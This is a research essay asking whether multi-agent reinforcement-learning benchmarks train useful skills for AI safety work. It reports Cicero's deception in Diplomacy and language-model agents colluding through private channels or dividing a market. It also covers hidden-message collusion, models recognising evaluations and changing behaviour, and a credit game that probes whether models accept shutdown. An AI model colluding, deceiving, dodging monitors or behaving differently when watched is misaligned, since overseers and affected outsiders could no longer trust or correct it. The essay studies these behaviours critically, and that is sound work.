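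Deception in Diplomacy is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would do elsewhere. An agent that can work out what its victim believes, keep track of what it has told each partner and wait for the right moment to act has abilities that would be just as useful outside the game. Whether it would use them there depends on its training, its instructions and what it stands to gain. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same position twice, once under the normal rules and once with an instruction from its user never to deceive anyone. If the model still lied despite the instruction, its lies would be hard to explain as part of the game.

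Cicero's case is close to that test because its developers had tried to stop it from deceiving people. The promise to England was within Diplomacy's rules but contradicted Meta's description of Cicero. We can learn more about other AI systems from the developers' confidence in Cicero's honesty than from its lies. The developers had a specific honesty check, complete records of the games and a good reason to look for deception, yet outsiders found the counterexamples.

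## Do the skills learned on these benchmarks transfer to work on advanced AI?

The argument that the five benchmarks are good preparation for work on advanced AI has three premises:

1. People who work on the benchmarks learn to reason about incentives, equilibria, unfamiliar partners and opponents that are themselves learning.
2. These abilities are scarce among people who work on AI alignment.
3. Research on the risks from interacting AI systems requires them.

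An argument for choosing the benchmarks over a game theory course, or a year of experiments with language-model agents, also needs evidence that the benchmarks teach these abilities at least as well.

A student would need to work on several benchmarks to learn all four abilities, because StarCraft combat teaches little about incentives, and partners in Hanabi always share the same goal, even when they are unfamiliar with each other.

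The claim of scarcity has some support. About half of Critch's motivation for writing *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) was a worry that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI safety benchmarks still test models in isolation. But a shortage of multi-agent research doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of people who could do it, since many alignment researchers may know game theory and have chosen to work on something else.

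### Critch's scores

Critch scored ten research areas on how much contributions to each one help with existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction. He also scored their educational value, meaning how much people who care about those risks learn by studying each area and contributing to it. Both scores bear directly on the transfer argument, but he calls them entirely subjective.

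| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 |
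| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | **2** | **6** |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 |

Critch gives MARL 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expects its main use to be helping companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He thinks the most helpful projects get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive environment, since this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But he warns that the same research could make it easier for machines to cooperate or collude without humans, who might then gradually lose their influence. Machines that are better and faster at cooperating might eventually replace people entirely.

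The educational score is higher because MARL researchers see firsthand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well. Critch believes most of the existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complexity of multi-agent systems, and from people underestimating that complexity until it causes harm.

His scores support learning from MARL more than continuing to work in it. But agent foundations, human-robot interaction, interpretability and computational social choice all score at least as high as MARL on educational value and higher on helpfulness. In his view, one advantage of human-robot interaction is that its researchers have to keep thinking about real people, whereas he classes MARL as an area that needs no humans.

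The kind of MARL Critch finds most interesting is decentralised training for competitive objectives in environments where the agents can communicate. He considers it the most representative of how AI systems from different institutions will interact. None of the five benchmarks quite fits that description in its usual form. Hanabi and StarCraft combat have a shared reward, while agents in Melting Pot and most sequential social dilemmas can't send messages. Diplomacy comes closest when models from different companies play it, but those models didn't learn the game by playing against one another.

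He also scored how neglected each area was, giving MARL a 5 for 2015, a 4 for 2020 and a forecast of 0 for 2030. If he is right, plenty of people will soon have MARL training. But he doubted the field would pay more attention to society unless arguments like his changed its thinking.

### Disagreements about the ranking

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the post as an exploration of technical approaches to governance but disagreed with part of its wider ranking. As Shah reads him, Critch gives low scores to preference learning and robustness because companies already have strong incentives to work on them, and worries more about governance. Shah was much more optimistic that governance would work out by default. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI systems pursuing unintended goals at about 10%, assuming no special effort to prevent it. Shah wasn't objecting to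 MARL in particular, but people who worry less about interactions between well-aligned systems will also place less value on skills for studying them.

Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that if we could make each AI system serve its user, the systems could represent people in the markets and democracies we already have. He asked which of the remaining risks technical research could address. He also said he would rank the areas, including MARL, differently, though he hadn't yet thought deeply about it. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and could speed up a destructive outcome.

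Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested that using the benchmarks to study how reinforcement learners behave in social dilemmas might reveal a harmful way that future systems are likely to coordinate, which a particular regulation might then prevent. This would require the findings to carry over to advanced AI, which is a stronger claim than saying that researchers' skills will.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and others, takes a more hopeful view of the field. It treats cooperation as an ability that researchers can study and build into AI systems. Hughes and Leibo had both worked on sequential social dilemmas, so the agenda is an example of benchmark researchers turning to broader questions. Critch's warning is about the same ability, and which view proves right will depend on whether people outside the cooperating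 group also benefit.

Three studies from 2026 show what research on these risks now involves, and so which skills it needs.

### Auditing a team for collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some language-model agents on a team would collude against the rest. The agents had to schedule meetings, share out software tickets or transfer patients between hospitals. They discussed the task before making their choices. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a channel that the others couldn't read.

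The tasks are distributed constraint optimisation problems, or DCOPs. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the team's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a few of those choices. All agents choose once. The researchers can therefore calculate what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, without running the whole conversation again. If $r_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s share of the reward when the team makes the choices $x$, the agent's regret is

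$$\delta_i(x) = \max_{x_i'}\, r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's choices. In words, regret is how much more the agent could have got while everyone else did the same. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If each member of the pair could have got 1 more point and everyone else could have got 3 more, the advantage is 2.

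A second measure came from a language model that read the conversations and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed when the researchers added the private channel:

| | Advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Pair told to maximise its own joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

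Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to, but the top row supports this only weakly. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time. The chance of 15 or more rising is only about 1%, so the evidence that models collude on request is much stronger. These are rough checks because they ignore the size of each change.

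The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. In one message, an agent from a pair with ordinary instructions claims a task that suits it and suggests another for its partner so that they don't duplicate work, as good teammates do. A fairer comparison would give the pair an extra channel that everybody could read.

The two measures are more useful together than separately. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In the software task, colluders who claimed authority or traded favours sometimes miscoordinated by converging on the same job, which more than doubled their own regret.

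### Language models that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which two language models run competing firms. Each repeatedly decides how much to make of two goods, and the price of a good falls as its total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. The set-up follows a 2024 study in which the price of a good was $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is its total quantity. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the opposite costs.

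With these numbers, we can work out what the firms gain by dividing the market:

| | Price of each good | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm makes both goods and responds as well as it can to the other | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only the good it can make more cheaply | 70 | 1,800 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own quantities. Dividing the market raises both firms' profits by about a quarter, and customers pay more.

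Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did 90 runs under each of three conditions: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the firms' prompts, and a system of warnings, fines and suspensions that software enforced. They measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the Nash equilibrium, and combined the results into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

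| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the collusion scale | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Firms run by GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban (an average of 3.60) than without it (2.93).

The enforced rules rest on a simple condition. If collusion brings an extra profit of $\Delta\pi$ per round, the chance of punishment is $p$ and the punishment costs $S$, then collusion stops paying when

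$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

In the example above, $\Delta\pi$ is about 356. If the software catches half of all collusion, the punishment has to cost at least 711. The lowest fine in the experiment took 35% of a round's profit, or 630 here, which would not be quite enough. The next-lowest fine took 75%, or 1,350, which would be enough.

The result probably overstates how well enforcement protects customers. The software used specialisation and dominance to decide which firms to punish, and the researchers used the same two signs to measure collusion. The firms could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. The prices customers paid would be a better test. The threat of punishment alone usually wasn't enough, since the software took action against a firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

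The study also included a form of cross-play by giving the two firms models from different companies in half of the runs. With no rules, these mixed pairs averaged about 3.2 on the collusion scale, compared with about 3.0 for pairs of the same model. So mixed pairs did not collude less, even though Hanabi agents from separate training runs often fail when paired. The firms had no private conventions to learn, because they could see each other's past quantities and their different production costs made it fairly obvious how to divide the market.

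### Classic games in high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public list of AI risks. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 604 of the list's 1,612 entries that involve several parties making strategic choices, match these to six simple two-player games, and write a story for each match. The model then filtered out poor stories, leaving 1,535. In one, which has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate the weapons programme, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits.

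Fifteen models, most of which newer ones have since replaced, played both sides of the stories. The table shows how often both choices together gave the highest total payoff:

| Game | The problem it poses | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
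| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best but risky | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way | 77% |
| Coordination | Both only need to match | 80% |
| No Conflict | None, included as a check | 100% |
| **All stories** | | **61%** |

The average covers a wide range of scores, from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures come from self-play. In cross-play, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average, and they fell most for the most cooperative models.

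Cobben and colleagues tried five remedies by adding text to the stories for six of the models. Telling the players that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts, and to 26% when the players could exchange messages first. Game theory helps to explain the increase. The best response to a driver who will swerve is to drive straight, so if each model hears that the other will swerve, both have a reason to drive straight. Someone who had studied Chicken could have predicted this.

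But the models' choices depended on more than the payoffs. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, models chose the Nash equilibrium, in which both defect, about 91% of the time. Even adding the payoff numbers to the stories made models more selfish in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In the Coordination game, many models matched by picking whichever option came first, and scores fell by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the order.

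GT-HarmBench also shares a weakness with most of the older benchmarks. Its main score adds up only the two players' payoffs, so it can detect miscoordination and conflict but not collusion.

### Where the tools came from

These studies needed people who could reason about several agents at once, which supports the premise that research on the risks requires such skills. However, few of the tools came from the five benchmarks:

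| Study | Tool | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | DCOPs, with regret to measure who gains | Research on cooperative multi-agent systems |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Nash equilibrium as a baseline, fines larger than the gain from collusion | Economics and game theory |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Rules that software monitors and enforces | Research on norms in multi-agent systems |
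| Cobben and colleagues | Two-player games, measures of welfare, mediators and contracts | Game theory and economics |
| Cobben and colleagues | Comparison of self-play with cross-play | Game-playing AI and MARL, including work on Hanabi |

A student could learn most of this from textbooks. Nakamura and colleagues considered using the Dec-POMDP, the standard model of cooperative MARL, but decided against it because in a task with many steps it is hard to separate what a coalition did from what the environment allowed it to do. Making that decision takes some knowledge of Dec-POMDPs, but not experience in training agents to win StarCraft battles.

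The benchmarks can give researchers practice at finding out why a group of agents got its score. Researchers who thought to hide the battlefield from StarCraft agents would also think to ask whether Colosseum's agents were colluding or just using an extra channel. Some methods have also carried over to language models with little change. For example, the Concordia contest adopted Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar agents. AlphaStar's exploiter training could carry over too.

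Still, these habits aren't unique to MARL. Cobben and colleagues found the effect of option order by shuffling the options, and people who work on language models already knew to worry about order. A student who starts with language-model agents would meet that problem early, whereas a Hanabi researcher might not know to look for it. The benchmarks' main advantage for teaching may be that they are small. A student can train a Coin Game agent from scratch and know exactly what it was rewarded for, which is much harder with a commercial language model.

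### Careers and funding

Several researchers have moved from multi-agent benchmarks or theory to work on AI risks:

- Christian Schroeder de Witt co-wrote the paper on QMIX, a leading method for StarCraft combat. He later co-wrote a 2024 study of how AI agents could collude by hiding secret messages in ordinary text.
- Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Jesse Clifton worked on Welfare Diplomacy, the version of the game that rewards peace, before they led the 2025 catalogue of multi-agent risks.
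- Shlomo Zilberstein and Ferdinando Fioretto, two of the researchers behind *COLOSSEUM*, had helped to write a 2002 paper on the complexity of decentralised control and a 2018 survey of DCOPs respectively.

Researchers have also moved from these benchmarks to work on AI capabilities. Noam Brown, one of the main developers of Cicero, later joined OpenAI and worked on its o1 reasoning model. Skill at building agents that plan well helps make AI more capable, whether or not it also helps make AI safe.

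These cases show that the move is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the benchmarks helped. They are also a biased sample, because searching the author lists of safety papers turns up people who went into safety and misses those who didn't. The people who created Welfare Diplomacy were already interested in cooperation between AI systems, so that interest may explain their later work better than anything they learned from the game.

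It's possible to get funding for multi-agent safety research without working on Hanabi or StarCraft. GT-HarmBench and Colosseum both test language models and use none of the five benchmarks. According to their acknowledgements, Schmidt Sciences supported both projects, and the Cooperative AI Foundation and several other funders of AI safety research also helped pay for GT-HarmBench. But two acknowledgements are weak evidence of how funders choose between applicants, or whether they count experience with MARL in an applicant's favour.

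Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the skills transfer. A test would need two groups of similar students, one that spent six months on MARL benchmarks and one that spent the same time on language-model agents. Both groups would then get the same new problem, such as working out whether a team of agents was colluding. Without such a test, the case for the benchmarks as training rests mainly on the judgement of people like Critch, and on careers that might have gone the same way without the benchmarks.

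## Do the benchmarks give researchers the wrong picture of advanced AI?

Researchers may learn false lessons from the benchmarks about how advanced AI systems behave, which would be worse than wasting time on benchmarks that teach no useful skills. Cecilia Elena Tilli makes much of the case for this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, where she argues that "another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful". She agrees that failures of cooperation could be catastrophic even among aligned agents, but she thinks cooperative behaviour in a toy game gives little reason to expect it anywhere else.

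She has four objections. Only the first is explicitly about MARL as well as language models, but the third also applies to agents that learn everything from one game:

| Objection | Agents trained from nothing in a game | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios are too simple to generalise from | Applies | Applies |
| Agents react to how the game is described, and already know the classic games | Doesn't apply | Applies |
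| Weak strategic ability can look like cooperation | Applies, especially early in training | Applies |
| Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test | Doesn't apply | Applies |

### Would more realistic tests generalise better?

Tilli sees a trade-off between simple and complex scenarios. Researchers can easily tell whether an agent cooperated in a simple game, but they can't easily predict what it would do in a more complicated situation. If an agent fails in a complex scenario, they may not know whether it was uncooperative or reasoned badly.

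The worry about simple games is well supported in MARL, where methods that had solved Hanabi struggled in Yokai, another cooperative card game. But more realistic benchmarks may also give researchers the wrong picture. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety benchmarks for language-model agents ranked 12 models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, where 1 means the rankings are identical and four random rankings would average 0.25.

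The four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, such as obeying harmful requests and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. A model could easily resist one of these and not the other, so some disagreement between the benchmarks is expected. None of the three was a multi-agent risk, so the result isn't evidence that simple games are good benchmarks. But it suggests that researchers who replace Hanabi with something more lifelike will still have to show that their findings generalise.

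### The same game in a different story

The evidence Tilli cites on framing comes from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four two-player games, each set in five different stories. The players were two heads of state, two chief executives, two industry leaders discussing environmental rules, two colleagues competing for promotion, or two friends. Each model played every combination of game and story 300 times, making 6,000 choices in total.

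In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 2. GPT-4 mostly defected in this game, but it always cooperated when the story was about friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the story than on the game. It often defected even in a game called Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. In one explanation, it preferred an option worth 2 points because 2 was "higher than the 3 points" it would otherwise get.

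However, the stories changed the model's goal as well as the setting. A model playing the chief executive was told to seek the largest profit for the firm, while one playing the friend was told to choose what was best for the friendship. The points were the same, but a model that cooperated with its friend may just have been following instructions.

All three models are now obsolete, and later results are mixed:

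- *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The study multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, but cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one.
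- *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) multiplied the payoffs in its prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10, and found no qualitative change.
- *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about paying into a common fund as a story about a community project. Llama 3.3 contributed about 94% of its tokens either way. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of free riders fell from 69% to 46%. The paper concludes that the wording didn't change the core behaviour, but a drop of a third seems too large to dismiss.
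- *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about friends raises cooperation by 31 percentage points compared with one about business. But it calculates this from published results, and its payoffs are identical to those of Lorè and Heydari, so it is probably the 2023 finding again and not a second confirmation.

Framing therefore often matters, but how much depends on the model. This is a good reason to distrust a result from a single prompt, but not to stop using games. People react to framing too, and we still learn from experiments on them. Lorè and Heydari mention research in which people chose differently depending on whether the same game evoked Wall Street or a community. Researchers can vary the wording and keep only the findings that hold across versions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for this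 and sets out a test that keeps the payoffs fixed while changing how the prompt describes the player, the rules and the history of play.

An agent trained from scratch in Commons Harvest can't read, so it can't react to a story. It can still learn to rely on irrelevant features of its environment, as the StarCraft teams did when they won without observing the battlefield.

The classic games also appear in language models' training data. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to a claim that groups of models develop social conventions by themselves. A model that recognises a coordination game may reproduce what its training data says about how players behave, which would undermine the claim that the convention emerged from the interaction. This matters less for predicting what deployed agents will do, because they will have been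 trained on the same literature. However, a model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may behave differently in a shipping negotiation that has the same payoffs but looks nothing like the textbook game.

### Cooperating without a reason

An agent may cooperate because it hasn't worked out how to gain by defecting. Tilli worries that researchers will take such cooperation as a sign of safety and learn that they were wrong when agents become more strategic.

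Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a way that makes this kind of cooperation visible. Six players each start with 40 units. The game has ten rounds, and in each one a player can put nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability $p$. Players who each pay a fair share of 20 keep 20. If nobody pays anything, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$:

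| Risk of catastrophe | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 |

When the risk is below 50%, the group does better by paying nothing. But four of the five models paid roughly a fair share at every risk level above zero, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk of catastrophe. A researcher who tested only at 90% risk would have seen what looked like sensible cooperation.

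Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models which strategy had the higher payoff. Several models' answers changed correctly with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. These models lacked a firm goal more than they lacked the ability to work out the game.

The prompt may partly explain this, because it never stated the player's goal and said that the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the payments at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a fair share at high risk. The researchers chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers, and stronger models might adapt better.

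Agents trained from scratch can create the same false impression. If researchers had stopped the early Commons Harvest experiment while the agents were still clumsy, they could have reported that the agents had learned restraint. MARL researchers can keep training and watch that apparent restraint disappear, but researchers who study a commercial language model may have to wait for the next model to make the same check.

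### Can the agents tell that it's a test?

The main early study of this question is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025). According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), the study had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

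These scores are areas under a curve known as the ROC curve, or AUROC. If $s$ is how strongly a model suspects that a transcript is a test, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

for a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.83 means that the model is more suspicious of the test in about 83% of such pairs, counting ties as half.

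*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with 12 models judging 746 newer transcripts, and they scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. The scores may partly reflect something other than recognising tests, because all the judges tended to find conversations written by Claude models more realistic. Among real conversations, differences in which model wrote them explained about 11% of the variation in how suspicious the judges were.

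Both studies measured what models can recognise when asked directly, not what they notice unprompted. In multi-agent games, researchers have mostly looked for signs of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. Cobben and colleagues found models recognising a test and adjusting to it in only 0.34% of the samples they checked from GT-HarmBench.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because models often don't mention a test even when told they are in one. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, had three models play a game about sharing credits. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its ordinary responses, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the figures rose only to 46% and 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mentioned a test or simulation in any condition. A model's failure to mention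 a test is therefore weak evidence about what it has inferred.

Two of the three models also became much less cooperative when the prompt described an evaluation. But the same prompt told them that success meant earning credits on average, so they may have been responding to the new goal. An experiment that changed only the sentence about the evaluation would separate the two explanations. *EvalDetectBench* cites studies from other settings in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness. The objection is therefore plausible for cooperation games, but these results don't show how large the effect is.

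Scores in Hanabi or StarCraft don't have this problem when the agents learned only from the game, but a researcher who has worked only with such agents may not think to check for it.

### Who is missing from the payoff table?

In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police question two suspects separately. The suspects "cooperate" by both staying silent, which is good for them and bad for anyone who wants the crime solved. The payoff table includes only the suspects' outcomes, not the victim's.

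Critics of the benchmarks can also object that a researcher who spends years raising cooperation scores may stop asking who else is affected. None of the five benchmarks counts harm to outsiders in its main score, and none requires a human to oversee the agents. This objection is close to Critch's warning that machines might learn to cooperate without us.

The same habit appears in safety research. Cobben and colleagues checked their scoring by comparing three definitions of the best outcome, based on the players' total payoff, the smaller of the two payoffs, and the product of their gains. The three definitions agreed in 90% of the stories. But they all count only the two players, so they can agree and still overlook anyone else affected.

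Mutual cooperation can be worse than mutual defection once effects on outsiders are counted. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier for sequential social dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives the players 6 points in total and mutual defection gives them 2. If mutual cooperation also takes 5 points from a bystander, its total falls to 1, which is less than the total for mutual defection.

The correction is easy to make once somebody thinks of it, and people from these fields have. Leibo and Foerster, who both worked on the benchmarks, also helped write the catalogue of risks that includes collusion. Lorè and Heydari end their paper by suggesting a test in which cooperating means forming a cartel. We can see the habit in how benchmarks are scored, but game theorists score the prisoner's dilemma the same way, so this isn't evidence that MARL researchers overlook collusion more often than other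 researchers do.

### What a simple game can isolate

Defenders of simple games can accept much of this and reply that the games are meant to isolate causes, not to predict behaviour. In Gathering, for example, Leibo and colleagues could change how fast the apples grew back and keep everything else the same. They could therefore show that scarcity is enough to produce aggression, even if their results don't predict how aggressive a trading agent will be.

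The credit game is a good test of this defence because Perrault and Wilder designed it to find out why language models cooperate. They point to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which appeared to sacrifice their own chances to help the group. These agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake or helped because it served some other goal. Their motive would affect how they behave once their interests diverge.

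In the game, each model pays 10 credits per round to keep running and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. Suppose a model has 9 credits and must choose between two sets of tasks. The first pays it 1 credit and the other model nothing, so it ends the round with zero and survives. The second pays it nothing and the other model 100, so it shuts down.

To test whether reputation matters, the researchers told models in one condition that future partners would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave more weight to the other model's credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred. Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly every partner, and being told this made little difference. This result supports the defence of the benchmarks because it helps distinguish models that cooperate for different reasons. It gives a reason to expect that Sol, but not Fable, would become less generous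 if nobody could see its choices.

Another comparison is harder to interpret. The researchers described the other model as either a "continuation" or a "fork" of the player, and in both cases said it had a copy of the player's entire context. Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if a "continuation" would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a "fork". Perrault and Wilder see this as evidence that Sol cares more about a model that seems closer to itself. But they changed only one word, and they warn that different framing could change the models' behaviour dramatically.

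The defence is therefore stronger for MARL agents than for language models, because the designer of Gathering controls everything its agents have experienced, whereas a language model has learned associations with a word like "continuation" from a vast amount of text. But a cause that operates in Gathering may not operate in advanced AI, and showing that it does requires separate evidence, such as the German data on petrol prices.

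### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties that make agents cooperate or not, instead of judging agents by whether they cooperate in a whole scenario. Her list, which came out of a 2025 workshop, has 27 properties in five groups. The properties include trustworthiness (whether an agent keeps commitments even at a cost), goal-directedness (whether it systematically aims for particular outcomes) and exploitability (how easily others can take advantage of it).

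The work is to find out how a property affects interactions, then measure how far a given agent has it. Researchers can measure a single property with many different tasks, which makes the property easier to separate from the effects of framing and general reasoning ability. Tilli also thinks at least some of these tasks would be harder to recognise as tests.

Exploitability shows how this could work. For the first step, we can reuse the results from Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game, where unconditional cooperators were easier to exploit than agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Suppose a company knows which kind of agent its own will face, and can either build a greedy agent or copy the other side's design:

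| Other side's agent | Reward for a greedy agent | Reward for a copy of the other agent | Gain from greed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 50.6 | 49.9 | +0.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | 30.0 | 41.6 | −11.6 |

Being greedy slightly raises an agent's reward against the agent that is easy to exploit and greatly lowers it against the other. This suggests that exploitable agents give companies an incentive to build greedy ones. The two kinds of agent differ in other ways too, so a proper study would vary exploitability alone.

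The second step is to measure exploitability in a particular model. Huynh and colleagues put each of their models in a group with five scripted partners that never paid anything. One player can pay at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so the group was certain to miss the target and any payment was wasted. An agent that still pays its fair share of 20 cuts its expected payoff from $40(1-p)$ to $20(1-p)$, a loss of half at any risk below 100%. All five models still paid something. This is a failure to protect oneself rather than exploitation in the strict sense, since the partners gained nothing from the wasted payments. A fuller test would also check whether a model makes up the difference when its partners pay too little.

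Researchers can then use simulations to check predictions based on the properties. From the first two steps, we might predict that agents which pay less will do better than these models and spread. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy those that earn more. In a population of six, the model that paid least did spread, and groups reached the target less often. But in larger populations that mixed at random, a model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Within a group, whoever pays least always earns most, as long as the savings have some chance of surviving. But a group with too many such players misses the target, and they lose their savings too. So a prediction based on exploitability alone would have been wrong for the larger populations.

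Tilli herself worries about choosing the wrong properties, and asks whether earlier work will become obsolete if researchers neglect an important property or define one badly. Exploitability shows how easily this could happen, because an agent that never contributes to anything would get a perfect score. Trustworthiness has a similar problem. In a post on open problems in AI safety, Dan Hendrycks and his co-author write that honesty helps AI systems cooperate and also undercuts collusion. That makes sense if the systems are honest with their overseers, but two pricing agents that always kept their promises to each other would make a more stable cartel. Tilli avoids calling any of the properties desirable because their effects depend on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed.

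Measuring properties doesn't eliminate framing effects either. If changing the scale of the payoffs changes how much a model cooperates, it could also change how exploitable the model appears. Tilli expects that current models' tendencies come mainly from being trained to be helpful and harmless, and that they reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. She therefore puts more weight on tracking how the properties change as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.
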